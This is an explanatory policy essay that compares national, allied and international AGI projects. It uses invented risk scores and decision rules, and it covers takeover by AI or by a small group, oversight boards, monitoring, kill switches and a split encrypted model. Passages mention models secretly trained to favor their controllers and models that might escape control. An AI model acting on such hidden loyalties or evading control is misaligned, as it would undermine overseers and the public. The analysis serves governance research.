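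A single project's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the computing power of all American companies could speed up their work and lengthen the country's lead. With a longer lead, the United States could pause without falling behind at the most dangerous stage, when AI has matched human ability but not yet far surpassed it.

Each step of that argument could fail. A merged project might be slower, because it would have more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas. China might respond by merging its own developers, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. If the American government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it would find pausing politically difficult however long its lead.

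The argument about security is just as uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help in defending them. It would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have. Forethought expects theft to become harder but the motive for it to become stronger. The added difficulty would probably keep most criminals and terrorists from stealing the model, but China has the resources to try harder.

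A merged project would have a clearer advantage in setting safety rules. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that such a project could use one set of thresholds for halting development, so the least careful company could not get ahead by ignoring them. A national project would still face foreign competitors.

### How one project could help a small group seize power

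Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do much of that work, so the people who controlled them would need fewer willing helpers.

A single project would make such a seizure easier. Its leaders could keep the best system for themselves, since no domestic competitor would have a similar one and nothing would force them to sell access. They could secretly train it to favor their interests, and fewer outside experts would be able to discover this. The project would also work so closely with the government that neither could check the other very well.

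Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes an extreme version of this danger. If developers can make an AI system follow instructions reliably, the people governing the first AGI project will decide whose instructions it follows. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate almost the entire economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The project would then be a world government in practice. The likelihood of this outcome depends on how fast AI progresses and how far one project can advance without outside help, both of which are unknown.

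A private company is the least likely to reach that position, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force, whereas a national project has no government above it. Forethought still thinks the danger of an accidental world government is a reason to prefer public control, because corporate rules were not designed to restrain political power and a chief executive with AGI might ignore the board. Forethought does not claim that this reason outweighs all the others.

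In its 2024 analysis, Forethought called it "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad. Its best guess was that merging Western developers would do more harm than good by concentrating power. It put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers do, and conceded that a large enough risk of AI takeover could outweigh the danger of concentrated power. It also thought that how well a single project was done mattered more than whether there was one project or several.

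### Sharing control among allies

The most detailed recent proposal for a shared project is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project's founders would all be allied democracies, despite the word "international" in the title. Its model is Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. Countries that didn't join but also stopped training frontier models would receive a share of the profits, while those that continued would lose access to AI-related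 trade. China could join, though not as a founder.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that kept to the rules, and other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%. Only countries could vote. The United States could decide most questions alone, but major ones, such as what values to give the AI system and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

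The founders' agreement is the more important of these two conditions. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, and only shares with votes counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. The proposal's draft treaty leaves out the founders' agreement, so under it the United States might be able to make even the major decisions alone.

Forethought argues that a coalition is less likely than a single country to become a dictatorship, because each member fears the others and will insist on checks. But involving more governments would slow decisions, which could let a competitor catch up or leave the project badly managed, and it would create more places from which someone could steal the model. The coalition's larger training runs would also bring AGI sooner. In exchange, members would have more control over when to stop and start,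 which is worthwhile only if they do stop. Forethought tentatively considers this the best feasible plan, but still worries that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would.

### Including rivals

An international project that included China could end the race that a national project might make worse, and it would have a stronger claim to act for humanity. But a project run by the UN would be harder to set up and would have to make more concessions to authoritarian governments, and disputes in the Security Council could paralyze it. If the project controlled all advanced AI, no outside competitor could resist it.

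Forethought supports a coalition of democracies partly by citing a survey of 24 countries. In the survey, 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an allied project. The survey is weak evidence about how governments would behave in a joint project, since respondents were answering a question about their own country.

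The effect on curtailed potential is disputed for all three versions. A monopoly could give people time to think before making permanent choices about the future, but it could also leave those choices to a few people and give everyone else less chance to try different ways of living. Forethought argues that most of the gain from giving more people a say comes from avoiding a dictatorship. Going from one person to 100 million is a 100-million-fold increase, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion is only about a tenfold increase. This reasoning assumes that each tenfold increase matters equally, and the billions of people left out might reject that assumption.

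The proposed treaty would be temporary, to avoid settling the future too early. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But a project powerful enough to rule the world could refuse to renegotiate, much as a government could refuse to end a pause.

### Applying the rules to the three versions

A single project could make disempowerment by AI systems less likely and disempowerment by a small group of people more likely, so the analyst should split the permanent disempowerment column into one for each.

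In the worked example, the single project scores 35 under permanent disempowerment, and continuing as now scores 45. Suppose that these scores are averages over two kinds of disempowerment, and that the single project is a national one. It scores 60 for disempowerment by AI and 10 for disempowerment by a human group, while continuing as now scores 35 and 55. These scores are invented, as are those for the other two projects.

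| Option | Extinction | Disempowerment by AI | Disempowerment by a human group | Curtailed potential | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | 25 | 35 | 55 | 75 | 25 | 45 |
| National project | 65 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 45 |
| Allied project | 60 | 55 | 45 | 50 | 45 | 25 |
| International project | 70 | 65 | 35 | 45 | 35 | 30 |

The international project dominates the national one, but only because its scores assume that China joins and the agreement holds. If the agreement collapsed after the members shared their research, the race might resume with more capable competitors, and the international project's extinction score could fall below the national project's 65. The allied project nearly dominates the national one, and would do so if the extra governments did not slow safety decisions or make theft easier.

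Maximin and minimax regret both select the allied project. It is also the only option that reaches a pass mark of 45 in every column, and no option does so at 50. But a government cannot choose it alone, because other governments have to agree.

### Whether takeover by people counts as much as takeover by AI

If nobody else will join, the government has to choose between a national project and continuing as now. That choice depends on how much disempowerment by a human group matters.

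| Rule | Both kinds of disempowerment count equally | Only disempowerment by AI counts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Continue as now (lowest score 25, against 10) | National project (40, against 25) |
| Minimax regret | Continue as now (largest regret 40, against 45) | National project (35, against 40) |
| Strict satisficing, pass mark 40 | Neither passes | National project |

Under minimax regret, continuing as now is the best choice only if a point in the human-group column is worth more than about 0.89 points in the other columns, so a small difference in weight between columns is enough to change the answer.

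Some people would give that column less weight because human rulers would probably keep some human values and might eventually give up power. Others would give it more because they share Karnofsky's worry about deliberate cruelty by a human ruler. A human seizure of power using AI would also make it easier for a misaligned system to take control, because the person would have to trust AI with weapons and security systems. If so, the national project's score of 60 for disempowerment by AI may be too high.

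When all four options are available, maximin and minimax regret both favor the allied project, whether or not the human-group column counts. But without that column, a lottery with an 80% chance of the international project and a 20% chance of continuing as now would score 61, 59 and 51, against 60, 55 and 50 for the allied project, so no set of weights would make the allied project the best choice. With the human-group column included, the lottery no longer wins everywhere, because it scores 39 in that column against the allied project's 45. On these scores, people who are not worried about a human takeover have little reason to prefer sharing control with allies, unless an international project is not feasible.

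### Whether safeguards lower the largest regret

The national project's largest regret comes from its score of 10 for disempowerment by a human group. If safeguards raised that score above 15, the project would beat continuing as now under minimax regret, but to do so under maximin it would need a score above 25. Raising the score beyond 20 would not reduce the largest regret further, because the project also falls 35 points short of the best option under curtailed potential.

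An improvement of just over five points sounds achievable, but the most detailed set of safeguards, proposed by Hastings-Woodhouse, addresses a different danger. Congress would create a board of technical experts that could stop the project. Before training a new model or using it internally, the project's staff would need a supermajority of the board to approve their safety case. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but extending the halt would require increasingly senior approval. Auditors would check that staff followed the rules, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe.

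Some of these ideas have worked elsewhere. Toyota lets anyone on a production line stop it. In its first year, a US system for urgent intelligence cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. These examples show that organizations can pass on bad news quickly and let junior staff stop work, but not that a board could restrain a president who wanted to use the project against political opponents.

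The record of expert oversight in government is less encouraging. Four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the first atomic bombs, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. The board that now oversees safety at US nuclear weapons facilities can require the Department of Energy to respond to its recommendations, but not to accept them.

Hastings-Woodhouse excludes the concentration of power from her proposal. She would limit the board to technical safety to keep it from becoming too powerful itself. The board could therefore block a model that might escape control, but not the use of a reliable model in a coup. Her safeguards would mainly raise the national project's scores for extinction and disempowerment by AI, where it is already within five points of the best option. The project's largest regret would stay at 45.

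METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in 2026, which is some evidence in favor of outside oversight. But OpenAI had let them in, whereas a national project could keep reviewers out by classifying its work. Reviewers looking for technical faults might also miss a plan to misuse a system that worked properly.

Limits on use address the danger more directly. Forethought suggests confining the project to basic training and safety tests, and requiring it to give private companies access to models almost as good as its best. Those companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them. This could raise the scores for both disempowerment by a human group and curtailed potential, because more people would have access to advanced AI. But a government can repeal its own rules, whereas competing companies have to keep offering good products to survive. As of 2024, Forethought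 had seen no convincing plan to stop a project from ignoring its limits once it had become very powerful.

Shared control looks more promising because it does not depend on one government obeying its own rules. In the plan based on Intelsat, half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to data center kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock it.

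Nobody has tested these protections on a project of this kind, and the plan includes the split model only "if technically feasible". A model has to be unlocked before it can run, so splitting it protects stored copies better than a system already running in an American data center. The kill switches would help only if the other governments noticed a takeover in time. Intelsat showed that countries could share a valuable technology under weighted voting and renegotiate the terms later, but its largest shareholder could never have used satellites to overpower the rest.

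Even if these protections worked perfectly, they might not lower the allied project's largest regret, which is 25 points under curtailed potential. Preventing a takeover would reduce that regret only if people also remained free to pursue different kinds of future.
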